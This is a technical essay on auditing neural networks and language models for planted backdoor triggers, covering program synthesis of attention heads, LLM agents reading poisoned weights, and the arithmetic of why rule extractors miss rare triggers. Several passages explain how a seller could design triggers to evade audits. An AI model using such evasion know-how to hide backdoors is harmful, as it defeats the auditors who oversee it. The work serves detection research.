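Some heads match neither hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues found that these heads were harmless in their benchmark, because their output was negligible or nothing later in the network used it. That is reassuring for honestly trained networks, but a seller could deliberately build a head that matches neither hypothesis.

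The architecture would allow a more careful audit than this procedure performs. An auditor can plot the output of an MLP with two inputs, including in regions that the validation data never reached. When both inputs are bits, there are only four cases to check. Larger networks take more work to audit because several modules often learn the same operation. For the two-bit task, a four-layer network produced 85 lines of code, which fell to 42 when training penalised large output weights. Redundant lines also give a seller more places to disguise a trigger as an ordinary formula.

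An auditor can't apply any of this to a network that already exists, because the developer has to choose the architecture before training. The auditor could train a Discrete Transformer to imitate the existing network, but that would be black-box extraction, whose results depend on the chosen inputs.

### Python programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced only a small part of existing language models. For each token, an attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can draw on. The researchers asked another language model to write Python functions that predict these weights from the text alone.

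In one study, researchers recorded the attention weights of every head in four models (BERT-base, GPT-2-small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B) on short, simple stories from the TinyStories data set. For each head, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of the strongest weights and asked for a program. They ran the program, showed Claude the program's best and worst results, and asked for one revision. The final library contains 1,664 programs, one for each head, and cost about $150 to produce.

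To score a program, the researchers compare its predicted weights Â with the real weights A:

overlap = Σ min(A_ij, Â_ij) / Σ max(A_ij, Â_ij).

Suppose a head puts 0.9 of a token's attention on the first word of the sentence and 0.1 on the previous word, while the program puts all of it on the first word. If we compare the two weights for each word, the smaller ones add up to 0.9 and the larger ones to 1.1, so the overlap is 0.9/1.1, or about 82%.

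For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, a program written for a different head scored higher than the one written for that head. Hayes and colleagues therefore gave each head the best match from the library. The mean overlap was then 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, the three models that read text from left to right. A table in the paper's appendix gives lower figures for GPT-2 (61%) and TinyLlama (67%). BERT, whose heads can draw on words in both directions, was much harder to match.

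An overlap score is easier to interpret when converted to the share of weight that is misplaced. If a program puts a share m of the weight in the right place, its overlap is m/(2 − m). An overlap of 69% therefore means that about 18% of the weight is misplaced, and 79% means about 12%.

Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads in the running models with the programs, starting with the best matches. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average across the three left-to-right models. On six question-answering benchmarks, replacing up to 30–40% of heads caused no significant loss.

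These results could mean that the programs are good substitutes for the heads, or that the heads contributed little to begin with. To find out, Hayes and colleagues also deleted the same heads in the same order. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deleting heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs did, at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two had indistinguishable effects until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. They think that the heads replaced first mostly attend to the first token and contribute little.

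The benchmarks distinguish less well between the two explanations. Deleting heads gave about the same scores as replacing them with programs until roughly half of GPT-2's heads, or a third of TinyLlama's, were gone. The benchmark results for these two models therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that programs can almost completely capture the role of up to 30–40% of heads. The perplexity results are better evidence that the programs contribute something, at least in GPT-2 and Llama-3B.

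In a third condition, the researchers replaced heads with programs from the wrong category, and perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time they had replaced 5–10% of the heads. A wrong program can therefore do much more damage than a missing head, but the comparison doesn't show that the best-matching program is right on rare inputs.

This method can miss a trigger in several ways. The summary given to Claude Sonnet 4 includes only the top 2.5% of attention weights, so it may omit a weak but important link. Even a strong link is missing if the trigger doesn't occur in the sampled stories. The score averages over ordinary text, which favours programs that describe a head's usual behaviour. Hayes and colleagues observe that many heads in Llama-3B mainly attend to the first token but occasionally do something else. A head that detected a trigger could show the same pattern, and a program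 that always chose the first token would still score well.

Most of the model also remains neural. The programs replace only a head's attention weights, which determine where it draws information from. The original network still supplies the numbers that the head carries between positions, the other heads and all the MLPs. If a backdoor lies in those parts, the modified model may still respond to the trigger, but an auditor who read all 1,664 programs would find no sign of it. Good benchmark results would not reveal the omission.

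### Code extraction and planted triggers

Searches of the preprint literature found no test of code extraction on a network with a planted trigger. The closest work, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), covers code extraction and planted triggers in separate experiments.

The extraction experiment used a small network that plays a simplified version of the video game Breakout. The language model GPT-6 Astra had written all 20,486 of the network's weights directly, without any training procedure. The researchers gave the weights and the game's rules to two AI agents, one based on Astra and the other on Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each to translate the network into Python without running the network or simulating the game.

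Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The agents also translated networks written by three other models, two of which played very badly, and the resulting programs again matched the networks in every state tested. The programs copied the networks' mistakes as well as their good moves, as an auditor would want.

The Breakout network was unusually easy to read, though. Only 815 of its weights are nonzero, and its second-layer units work as on/off switches. A network trained on the same game in the usual way has almost no zero weights. Goworek and colleagues also trained networks on three new games and asked Astra to describe each game from the weights. Astra recovered the board layout but mostly missed how the game worked, such as which action hits a target.

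A language model may also fill such gaps with something familiar. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers but no tools. One classifier sorted satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude described it as a classifier of animal photos from CIFAR-10, a well-known data set. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs of a network that was trained on CIFAR-10, Claude still found which outputs belonged together but named them according to the usual order, so it misnamed every pair it interpreted. Most of these results come from single runs, and Claude was asked to describe the networks, not to write code. But if a model that writes code makes the same kind of guess, it will tend to write the program that such a network usually implements and leave out the backdoor.

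Goworek and colleagues trained 190-million-parameter language models and poisoned some to produce gibberish after a particular keyword. Astra had to pick the poisoned model from a pair by reading the weights as text, without running any code. It succeeded in all 10 runs when the poisoned examples were mixed throughout training. When the poisoned examples appeared only in extra training at the end, it succeeded in 7 of 10, which is too few to rule out guessing.

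Astra never identified the keyword, even when it picked the right model. In the models poisoned throughout training, it detected that some very rare tokens had been trained when they should have been almost untouched. It mistook these tokens for the trigger, which would have sent an auditor looking for the wrong input. The tokens were probably traces of the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary.

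A harder version of the task used adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify an existing model. One adapter in each pair was harmless, and the other had a backdoor that made the model insert malicious links or refuse all requests. Astra chose correctly in 13 of 32 runs at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one, no better than chance. It did not find the keyword or describe the behaviour in any of the 64 runs. Goworek and colleagues mention recent reports of agents completing comparable audits, but on much smaller networks or with Python.

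Combining the two kinds of experiment would not be difficult, because the transformers that Huang and colleagues decompiled are small and their code is public. A researcher could train one to sort numbers in ascending order except when two particular numbers appear side by side, then check whether the extracted program contains the exception. Varying how often that pair occurs in the inputs used for pruning would show how rare a trigger has to be before the extracted program omits it.

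## Why would a fitted surrogate lose a rare trigger?

The loan network from the first section reverses its ordinary rule, the 8-leaf tree T, on one application in 65,536. An extractor that fits a surrogate to the network's outputs can lose this exception when it samples inputs, chooses queries, limits the surrogate's size, or ranks the finished rules for a reader. The arithmetic for each step also shows which triggers would survive.

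### Too few examples

Suppose the auditor draws n applications at random and records the network's answers. Write p = 2^−16 for the share of applications that contain the trigger. The sample then contains np triggered applications on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

With 10,000 applications, the trigger appears 0.15 times on average, and the chance that it appears at all is 14%. In about six audits out of seven, the data contain no example of the trigger, and any method that fits only those data will return the same surrogate as it would for a network without the trigger. For a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once, np has to be about 3, which takes about 196,000 applications.

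One triggered application doesn't reveal the trigger, because it doesn't show which 16 of its 40 values matter. An auditor who already has T could collect several exceptions and look for inputs that have the same value in all of them. Each of the 24 irrelevant inputs has the same value in all k exceptions by chance with probability 2^−(k−1). With ten exceptions, there is a 95% chance that only the trigger's inputs are constant, and collecting ten takes about 655,000 applications on average.

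A small network can answer that many queries in minutes, so an auditor could feasibly find a 16-input trigger by sampling. But the required sample doubles with every input the seller adds to the trigger. If the trigger used all 33 inputs that T leaves free, the auditor would need to sample about 26 billion applications for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The assumption that all applications are equally likely also helps the auditor. A sampler like TREPAN's draws each input separately at its usual frequency. If each of the 16 trigger values occurred in only one application in ten, such a sampler would produce the full pattern once in 10^16 attempts on average.

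### One question at a time

Most tree learners are greedy: they pick the question that looks best at each step, without planning several questions ahead. Suppose a leaf of T refuses all its applications, but the network approves a small share p of them. The leaf's Gini impurity, the chance that two random applications from it get different answers from the network, is 2p(1 − p).

Now split the leaf with a question about one of the 16 trigger inputs. Half of the applications have the wrong value, so none of them is triggered and their impurity is zero. The other half contains all the triggered ones, which make up a share 2p of it, so its impurity is 2(2p)(1 − 2p). The average over the two halves is 2p(1 − 2p), and the gain from the question is

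2p(1 − p) − 2p(1 − 2p) = 2p² = 2^−31,

or about 5 in 10 billion.

No other question has any gain inside this leaf, so a learner with unlimited samples would still choose the right one and, if the size limit allowed, build a tree that includes the trigger. But Bastani and colleagues drew only 200 samples per node in one of their two main experiments and 1,000 in the other. A sample of 1,000 applications from this leaf contains 0.015 triggered ones on average. When it contains none, every question has a gain of exactly zero and the algorithm stops.

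A single triggered application in the sample can even make the tree worse. If a leaf holds n sampled applications and one is an exception, the gain from a question is

(2/n)(1/m − 1/n),

where m is the number of applications on the exception's side of the split. The best question is therefore the one that happens to leave the exception in the smallest group, whether or not it concerns a trigger input. With a thousand applications, about seven such questions isolate the exception. The new leaf then covers one in 128 of the applications in that part of the tree, and almost none of them contain the trigger, so the larger tree is less faithful than T.

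The fresh inputs that TREPAN and the method of Bastani and colleagues draw at every node would help a great deal further down the path to the trigger:

| Trigger questions already on the path | Share of inputs triggered | Expected number in 1,000 fresh inputs | Gain from the next trigger question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 65,536 | 0.015 | 0.0000000005 |
| 4 | 1 in 4,096 | 0.24 | 0.0000001 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 3.9 | 0.00003 |
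| 12 | 1 in 16 | 62.5 | 0.008 |
| 15 | 1 in 2 | 500 | 0.5 |

Each correct question about the trigger doubles the share of triggered inputs and quadruples the gain from the next question. But the learner has to choose the first several questions from samples that almost never contain the trigger. Nothing in those samples favors the correct questions, so the learner never draws the later samples in which the trigger is more common. In TREPAN, the 95% stopping rule that Craven and Shavlik used would also end a path of trigger questions at any point before the twelfth.

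A greedy learner needs roughly ten triggered applications in a node to tell the trigger inputs from the irrelevant ones, for the same reason that the auditor who collects exceptions by hand does. That again means about 655,000 samples, but now in each of T's eight leaves.

A seller can remove even the faint first signal by making the trigger fire when 17 inputs match either a secret pattern or its exact opposite. The share of triggered applications is still 2^−16, but each of the 17 inputs is "yes" in half of them, so a question about any one input has a gain of exactly zero, however large the sample. The same weakness made a conventional tree learner fail on XOR. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019), in *Top-down induction of decision trees*, explain that it affects every learner that scores questions by impurity, including ID3, C4.5 and CART. A 4-leaf tree computes the XOR of two inputs exactly,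 yet such a learner may build a tree whose size grows exponentially with the total number of inputs before it does better than chance. They also prove that these learners can build far larger trees than necessary for some functions unlike XOR, in which changing an input from "no" to "yes" can only push the answer one way.

One remedy is to score combinations of inputs. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues do this in *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (2020). They add up an input's correlations with the answer, both alone and together with small groups of other inputs, and give larger groups less weight. This solves XOR but does little for rare triggers. Even if every group counted in full, a trigger input's score inside a leaf of T would only be the chance that changing that input changes the network's answer, which is 2^−15, or 3 in 100,000.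 Their guarantee also allows an extra error ε that the user chooses, so T can miss the trigger and still satisfy the guarantee unless ε is below 2^−16. The bound on the tree's size has 1/ε² in the exponent, so it is meaningless for an ε that small.

### The price of the exception

In a program, the backdoor costs one line and a list of 16 values:

```
def decide(x):
    answer = T(x)
    if all(x[i] == v for i, v in trigger): answer = flip(answer)
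    return answer
```

The equivalent 136-leaf tree has to spell out the pattern below every leaf of T. Below a leaf that refuses, the chain of questions looks like this:

```
value 1 matches?  no  -> refuse
                  yes -> value 2 matches?  no  -> refuse

yes -> ...

...  value 16 matches?  no  -> refuse
                        yes -> approve
```

The eight chains have 17 leaves each. Testing for the trigger first doesn't save any leaves, because each of the 17 ends of the trigger chain would need its own copy of T's 8 leaves.

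A rule list falls between the two. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) cites Rivest's 1987 result that rule lists can express strictly more than trees of the same size, where size is the depth of the tree or the length of the longest rule. If none of T's questions is redundant, four of its leaves approve and four refuse. The list then needs five extra rules before the rules for T. The first four refuse triggered applications that T would approve, and the fifth approves all other triggered applications. A backdoor that approved every triggered application would need only one extra rule.

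A tree limited to 16 leaves, about the size that Craven and Shavlik allowed, can't fit even one chain. Part of a chain doesn't help either, because the triggered applications don't form a majority at the end of the chain until the sixteenth question is in place. The first 15 questions therefore leave the tree's answers and its fidelity unchanged, and the sixteenth raises fidelity by 2^−19, or about 2 in a million.

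Better search doesn't remove this problem. The exact solvers that *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes don't have to choose questions greedily, but many of them minimise

(share of disagreements) + λ × (number of leaves or rules).

A chain adds 16 leaves and removes 2^−19 of the disagreement, so it is worth including only if λ is below 2^−23, about 1 in 8 million. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) proves more generally that every leaf of an optimal tree must classify at least a fraction λ of the data correctly. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) proves that every rule in an optimal list must apply to at least a fraction λ of the inputs. With λ = 0.001, a rule for the trigger would have to apply to about 65 times as many inputs as it does. A perfect solver would therefore leave the trigger out even if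 its data contained plenty of examples.

Pruning can remove a trigger that an extractor has already found. Elomaa and Kääriäinen (2011), in *An Analysis of Reduced Error Pruning*, study a method that works upwards from the bottom of a finished tree, replacing a branch with a single leaf whenever this doesn't increase the number of errors on a separate set of examples. They point out that the method always removes a branch that none of these examples reaches, and that Quinlan, who introduced it in 1987, had already noted that it might remove rare special cases. A set of 10,000 random applications has an 86% chance of not containing the trigger. Pruning the complete 136-leaf tree with a set that lacks the trigger would collapse all eight chains and leave T.

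Even if the 10,000 applications included a triggered one, it would preserve only part of the one chain it reached. After about ten matching values, it would probably be the only application left in the branch, so the pruning method would replace the remaining questions with a leaf that gives the reversed answer. The resulting tree would show a trigger with about ten conditions that is roughly 64 times as common as the real one.

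Elomaa and Kääriäinen call reduced error pruning a baseline that people seldom use in practice, partly because it prunes too much. Some pruning is still justified, because earlier work they cite found that rules covering few examples account for few of a model's decisions but most of its errors. Although a network's answers lack the random noise of real data, a branch that a learner builds around one sampled exception is usually wrong, as the seven-question branch was.

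### Low in the ranking

A rule that survives all this may still escape the reader. In Friedman and Popescu's simulations, RuleFit typically kept about a tenth of its 2,000 to 5,000 candidate rules, which is too many to study one by one. They suggest looking first at the rules with the highest importance,

importance = |a| × √(s(1 − s)),

where a is the rule's weight and s its support. The square root is the standard deviation of a quantity that is 1 when the rule matches and 0 when it doesn't. It equals 1/2 for a rule that matches half of all inputs and almost exactly 1/256 for a rule with s = 2^−16. With equal weights, the trigger rule therefore counts 128 times less.

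Its weight will probably be smaller as well. Suppose the fit uses squared error, and let e be the average amount by which the other rules' prediction falls short on the m training examples that match the rule. With the other weights held fixed, the best weight is

a = e − λ/(2m),

or zero if e is positive but the result would be negative. A rule that matches 5,000 examples loses λ/10,000 of its weight, and a rule that matches one example loses λ/2. Friedman and Popescu could have rescaled the rules to even this out. They chose not to, because rules that depend on very few observations make the model's predictions less stable. That is a sensible choice for prediction.

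They also define a local importance for a single input x, |a| × |r(x) − s|, where r(x) is 1 if the rule matches x and 0 otherwise. On a triggered application, the trigger rule's weight is multiplied by almost 1, while the weight of a rule with s = 1/2 is multiplied by 1/2. This ranks the rare rule near the top, but only for an auditor who already has a triggered application to examine.

In *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, Sovrano (2025) drops the support factor from RuleSHAP and ranks rules by absolute weight |a| alone, because a planted trigger may affect only a small subset of cases. This moves a rare rule with a large weight up the ranking, but it can't recover a rule that the trees never proposed or whose weight the fit set to zero.

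### Which triggers survive

If the backdoor's trigger is instead a single input that T doesn't use and that is "yes" in 1% of applications, a sample of 10,000 contains about 100 triggered applications. Inside an ordinary leaf, a question about that input separates them perfectly from the rest, so the gain is the leaf's whole impurity, 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.02. A greedy learner finds this question as soon as it has built T. The tree grows from 8 leaves to 16, and the rule's importance is still a fifth of that of a rule with s = 1/2 and the same weight.

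TREPAN with its published settings would still miss this trigger. It stops splitting a leaf once it is 95% pure, and an ordinary leaf is 99% pure, so it would never search for the split that isolates the trigger.

Between these two cases, the outcome depends on how many inputs have to match together:

| Trigger | Expected number in 10,000 inputs | Gain from the first question | Leaves in the full tree | Reduction in importance |
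|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input, "yes" in 1% | 100 | 0.02 | 16 | 5 times |
| Pattern of 4 inputs | 625 | 0.008 | 40 | 2 times |
| Pattern of 8 inputs | 39 | 0.00003 | 72 | 8 times |
| Pattern of 16 inputs | 0.15 | 0.0000000005 | 136 | 128 times |

With 10,000 samples and no tight limit on size, a greedy extractor should keep the 4-input pattern. The 8-input pattern is doubtful, because each leaf of T would receive only about five triggered examples. The 16-input pattern is almost certain to disappear. The first question about it has a far smaller gain than the question about the one-input trigger, partly because the pattern is rarer and partly because one question tests so little of it. A greedy learner can also miss a common trigger, since an XOR of two inputs can affect half of all applications even when a question about either input alone has no gain.

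Many accidental faults resemble the one-input case. A network that mishandles a missing value or one group of patients makes errors on a noticeable share of ordinary inputs. The flaws that Liu and Yang's auditor found were of this kind. But a seller hiding a backdoor can choose a long pattern that ordinary inputs would rarely contain.

### Weighting the costly inputs

The methods above value an input by how often it occurs. An alternative is to value it by how much a mistake on it would cost. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, do this for networks that control something step by step, such as the paddle in the video game Pong. Their method, VIPER, repeats the following steps:

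1. Play the game with the current tree, or with the network in the first round, and record the situations that arise.
2. Label each situation with the action the network would take, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the data, choosing each situation s with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit an ordinary decision tree to the training set with CART.

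At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best. The weight of a situation is

V(s) − min_a Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total future reward if the network stays in control, and Q(s, a) is the reward if the controller takes action a now and the network takes over afterwards. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible action. It is high when the ball is about to pass the paddle and low when any move would do.

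An invented game of T steps in the paper shows how badly fidelity can rank two controllers. The controller that disagrees with the network on only one step earns no reward, while the one that disagrees on all but one step earns almost the maximum.

In Pong, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while the tree from DAgger, a similar procedure without the weights, needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees aren't the best possible for their size. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to several controllers acting together.

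The right weights would solve some of the loan auditor's problems. If each triggered application counted 65,535 times as much as an ordinary one, the two kinds would have equal total weight. A question about a trigger input inside an ordinary leaf would then have a gain of 1/6, and a chain of 16 questions would easily justify its size. But the auditor would still need about ten different triggered applications, because copies of a single one can't show which of its values matter. If the sample contains none, weighting can't help. VIPER has the same limit, since it can only weight situations that come up during play.

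VIPER also needs a measure in advance of how harmful a wrong action is. In a game, the rewards and the network's training can supply this measure. A bank would have to set it itself, without knowing which applications are triggered. For example, it could give large loans more weight, but that would help only if the trigger tended to appear in them.

A seller can manipulate the weight given to a situation if it is calculated from the network's own outputs. When no Q-function is available, VIPER calculates this weight from the logarithms of the probabilities that the network assigns to its actions. With two possible actions, a situation in which the network is 99% sure of its choice gets a weight of ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. The seller could train the backdoored network to favour the reversed answer by only 51% to 49%, which would reduce the weight to 0.04.

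Losing a trigger does no harm in VIPER's intended use, because the tree replaces the network. Bastani and colleagues check the tree with a verification tool. In a simplified Pong, they found that the tree could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. They corrected the fault and proved that the new tree never loses. The original network handled that ball correctly, but they note that they can't tell whether it fails in other situations. An auditor whose bank keeps using the network needs triggered inputs before any weighting can help. These could come from a search for inputs on which the surrogate and the network disagree.

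## Do rule extractors find triggers that were planted for them?

The arithmetic for the loan network suggests that extractors will find common triggers and miss rare ones. A researcher can check this by planting a known trigger, running an extractor and looking for the trigger in the extracted rules. In the most detailed test of this kind, Sovrano compared decision trees, RuleFit and a new extractor, RuleSHAP, on five language models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

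### From text to scores

These extractors need numerical inputs, but language models take text. Sovrano therefore had each model score thousands of topics, all related to climate action, health or gender equality, from 1 to 5 on 11 properties: conceptual density, technical complication, commonality, social controversy, unambiguity, variation between regions, variation over time, interdisciplinarity, positivity, negativity and neutrality. "Air pollution", for example, scored 5 for commonality. The extractors received only these scores, divided by 5.

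Each model then answered prompts of the form "Explain air pollution", and each answer received seven scores. Software measured its length, reading difficulty, sentiment and subjectivity. A language model rated how far it framed the topic selectively, overloaded the reader or oversimplified. An extractor had to find rules that predict one of these seven scores from the 11 topic scores.

### Fourteen things to find

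A small program around the model planted the triggers. It looked up a topic's stored scores and added an instruction to the prompt if they met a condition. There were three sets of conditions:

- **One feature.** If commonality was 4 or less, the model had to answer in a single sentence, and otherwise in several paragraphs.
- **Two features together.** If commonality was at most 2 and positivity at least 3, the model had to write several paragraphs. A positivity of 4 or 5 brought a further instruction to be subjective and negative.
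- **Disconnected ranges.** This set kept the two-feature conditions and added another. If interdisciplinarity was 1, 3 or 5, but not 2 or 4, the model had to use convoluted language.

One instruction can change several outputs, so Sovrano counted each pairing of a condition with an affected output as a separate trigger to recover. That gives 3 triggers in the first set, 5 in the second and 6 in the third, for a total of 14, or 70 across the five models.

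An extracted rule counted as an exact match if it predicted the right output, used the right features and had equivalent thresholds. For example, a tree may express a positivity of at least 3 as "positivity > 0.5", where 0.5 is halfway between the rescaled values 0.4 and 0.6. For each trigger, the extractor received a score of 1/r, where r was the rank of the first exact match. If only the top-ranked rule counts, the average score is the share of triggers whose exact match ranked first.

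### Exact recovery

On that strictest measure, RuleFit averaged 0.314 and RuleSHAP 0.571, which amounts to 22 and 40 of the 70 triggers. Decision trees recovered none:

| Set of conditions | Decision tree | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Two features together | 0 of 25 | 8 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
| Disconnected ranges | 0 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

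The trees' complete failure is partly a result of the scoring. They produced between 648 and 1,058 rules per model, and a rule read off a leaf includes every condition on the path to it. A tree could split on commonality at its root, with exactly the planted threshold, and still fail to match because every leaf below adds other conditions. RuleFit avoids this problem by also turning the inner nodes into candidate rules. The zero shows that a reader would not have found the planted behaviour stated as a rule of its own, but the trees may still have captured it.

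Disconnected ranges were hardest for the other two extractors. A rule made of upper and lower limits covers one unbroken range, so no single rule can include 1, 3 and 5 while leaving out 2 and 4. The scores for this set may be too high, because its effects on length and subjectivity carry over from the two-feature conditions. For GPT-4o, RuleSHAP also got a perfect score on every output that software measured, including reading difficulty, so a rule for part of the disconnected range presumably counted as correct.

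The instruction to write convolutedly also had much less effect on some models than on others, and an extractor can't recover a rule that hardly affects the output. Sovrano measured the statistical dependence between interdisciplinarity and reading difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, and found values ranging from 0.06 in one model to 0.85 in another.

RuleSHAP's lead over RuleFit comes mostly from the outputs rated by a judge. On the four outputs measured by software, RuleFit ranked the exact rule first for 17 of 30 triggers and RuleSHAP for 22. On the judged outputs, RuleFit did so for 5 of 40 and RuleSHAP for 18. Sovrano treats the judge's ratings as supplementary evidence because the judge was the audited model itself without the planted instructions. If the judged outputs are excluded, RuleSHAP still does at least as well as RuleFit on every model, but its overall lead is smaller.

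### A near tie on coverage

The gap almost disappears when the extractors are scored by which topics their rules cover. Sovrano compared the topics that match the highest-ranked rule for each output with the topics that set off the planted instruction. The Matthews correlation coefficient measures the agreement, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. The median was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit. With the top ten rules together, it was 0.83 and 0.82.

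The two tests differ because an incorrectly stated rule can still cover nearly the right cases. Suppose a trigger applies to 300 of 1,000 topics, and an extracted rule has the right conditions plus an extra one that excludes 60 of the 300. The rule scores zero for exact recovery, but its coefficient is 0.86. According to Sovrano, most of the missed triggers were near misses like this, with the right output or direction but a wrong condition or threshold.

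A nearly correct rule can be almost as useful to an auditor as an exact match. An auditor who reads that a model writes at length about uncommon, positive topics can query the model further and correct the threshold. RuleSHAP therefore helps mainly by stating triggers more cleanly than RuleFit, and much less by detecting triggers that RuleFit misses. The published coverage scores leave out the decision trees, so we can't tell from them how much of the planted behaviour the trees had captured.

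### What RuleSHAP changes

Like RuleFit, RuleSHAP grows many small trees and then selects rules with a lasso penalty, but it steers both stages with Shapley values, which divide credit for an output among the inputs. To compute them for one topic, the method starts with all 11 scores at their minimum, switches them to their real values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output. A score's Shapley value is the average change it causes over many orders of switching.

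The intermediate steps are combinations of scores for which there may be no topic, and nobody can ask a language model to explain a list of scores. RuleSHAP instead uses the answer to the real topic with the most similar scores. It then gives each feature i an overall weight,

w_i ∝ mean|φ_i| + SD|φ_i|,

where φ_i is the feature's Shapley value and the mean and standard deviation run over all topics. The weights add up to 1 and enter the extraction twice:

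1. When growing a tree, the algorithm considers about one feature at each level, drawn at random in proportion to the weights.
2. The lasso penalty on a rule is divided by the average weight of the features in it, so rules about influential features are more likely to survive.

The first use of the weights does most of the work. Sovrano tested versions of the method with one or both uses removed:

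| Version | Exact rule ranked first |
|---|---|
| RuleFit | 22 of 70 |
| RuleSHAP with all features weighted equally | 13 of 70 |
| Weights in the penalty only | 13 of 70 |
| Weights in tree growing only | 33 of 70 |
| Weights in both (RuleSHAP) | 40 of 70 |

The improvement makes sense because Shapley values, unlike a greedy learner's scores, reflect features that matter only in combination with others. In XOR, both relevant inputs get a positive weight and the irrelevant ones get zero, so drawing features by weight would lead the trees to use the relevant pair.

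Sovrano chose to add the standard deviation because this ranked the features in the planted triggers higher than the mean or the maximum did. Sovrano therefore used the same benchmark to help design RuleSHAP and to evaluate it, so the result may be too favorable.

None of this would help with a rare trigger. Suppose a feature changes the output by an amount e, but only on a share p of inputs. The mean of |φ| is then pe and its standard deviation is e√(p(1 − p)). Their sum is e when p = 1/2 and about e/255 when p = 2^−16. The algorithm would therefore draw the rare feature about 255 times less often than the common one and penalise rules about it about 255 times more heavily. RuleSHAP drops RuleFit's support factor from the final ranking, but both earlier stages still put rules about rare features at a disadvantage.

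The published settings would exclude the loan network's backdoor. They limit trees to five levels, so a rule can have at most five conditions, but the trigger has sixteen.

### Common triggers and the right features

The planted triggers were complex but common. Sovrano generated topics at every score level of every property, aiming for at least 60 per level in each of the three subject areas. If all scores were equally common and independent, the one-feature condition would apply to 80% of topics, the two-feature condition for long answers to 24%, and the condition on interdisciplinarity to 60%. The instruction to be negative would apply to at least 16%, which is about 10,000 times as often as the loan network's trigger occurs. Each model had between 4,179 and 10,544 topics, so every extractor had hundreds of triggered examples.

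The benchmark could easily be extended to rarer triggers. On the same assumption, a condition that fixes five of the 11 scores at exact values would apply to one topic in 3,125, so each model's data would contain one to three examples. Plotting recovery against the number of fixed scores would show where each extractor starts to fail.

The extractors also received the same 11 scores that the program used to plant the triggers, so every trigger was a short rule about features they already had. A real attacker would be more likely to use a particular word or phrase. Two topics can have identical scores even if only one contains that word, and no rule about the scores could tell them apart. Sovrano acknowledges that the method needs a suitable set of features in advance and says that every explanation method has this constraint.

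The triggers were in the instructions, and the models' weights never changed. This alone makes no difference to a black-box extractor, which uses only the models' answers. But the surrounding program detected the triggers without error, so the models never had to recognise them. When a network learns a trigger during training, the boundary between inputs that activate it and inputs that don't may be imprecise, which would make an exact rule harder to find.

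An auditor would also lack the list of planted triggers. RuleSHAP returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, and it finds rules of the same form in models that nobody has tampered with. The unmodified GPT-4o, for example, already wrote longer answers about common topics, the same direction as the first planted condition. Recovering a rule therefore does not show that someone planted it. A follow-up, *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026), uses RuleSHAP to propose rules and then searches for the neurons behind them, but its main tasks are arithmetic and jailbreaking, with no planted triggers.

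### Planted rules that a surrogate can leave out

Even a common planted rule can disappear when the surrogate has to be small. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, imagine a bank that approves an applicant only if every attribute, including membership of a favoured group, has a favourable value. They prove that, if the attributes are independent, a tree grown with the Gini criterion splits on them in a fixed order, starting with the attribute whose favourable value is rarest among applicants.

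Suppose that half of all applicants earn enough, 70% have never missed a payment and 90% belong to the favoured group. The tree splits on income first, then payments, then group. If a regulator limits the tree to two levels, the result is a reasonable-looking lending policy with a fidelity of 96.5%, but it omits the planted rule that the bank refuses everyone outside the favoured group. That rule affects one applicant in ten, and a third level would reveal it.

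A surrogate can also replace the planted rule with something more acceptable. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model that predicts whether defendants will flee or reoffend if released on bail. The model relied on two features that law students had said it should not use. The researchers then fitted rule sets to the model's answers while forbidding any mention of those features. Because other features are correlated with the forbidden ones, two of these rule sets still had fidelities of 97.3% and 98.2%, compared with 98.9% for one that included the forbidden features. Of the law students who saw the model itself, 9.1% would have trusted it enough to deploy it, compared with 70% and 88% of those who saw one or the other of the two rule sets that left the features out.

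That experiment shows what an extractor designed to mislead can hide. Because the researchers controlled which features each rule set contained, it can't tell us how often an extractor without that aim would miss the forbidden features.

### Rules fitted to triggered inputs

Tree learning works much better on backdoors when triggered inputs are already in the sample. In *AntidoteRT*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to give one particular answer whenever a small white square appeared in the corner. This training put the trigger into the networks' weights, which the RuleSHAP study did not do. They ran each network on clean and triggered test images with known correct labels, recorded the activations in the last hidden layer, and fitted a decision tree to separate correct answers from mistakes. Because the networks were accurate on clean images, most mistakes came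 from the trigger, so the most common rule for a mistake pointed to the attacker's chosen answer.

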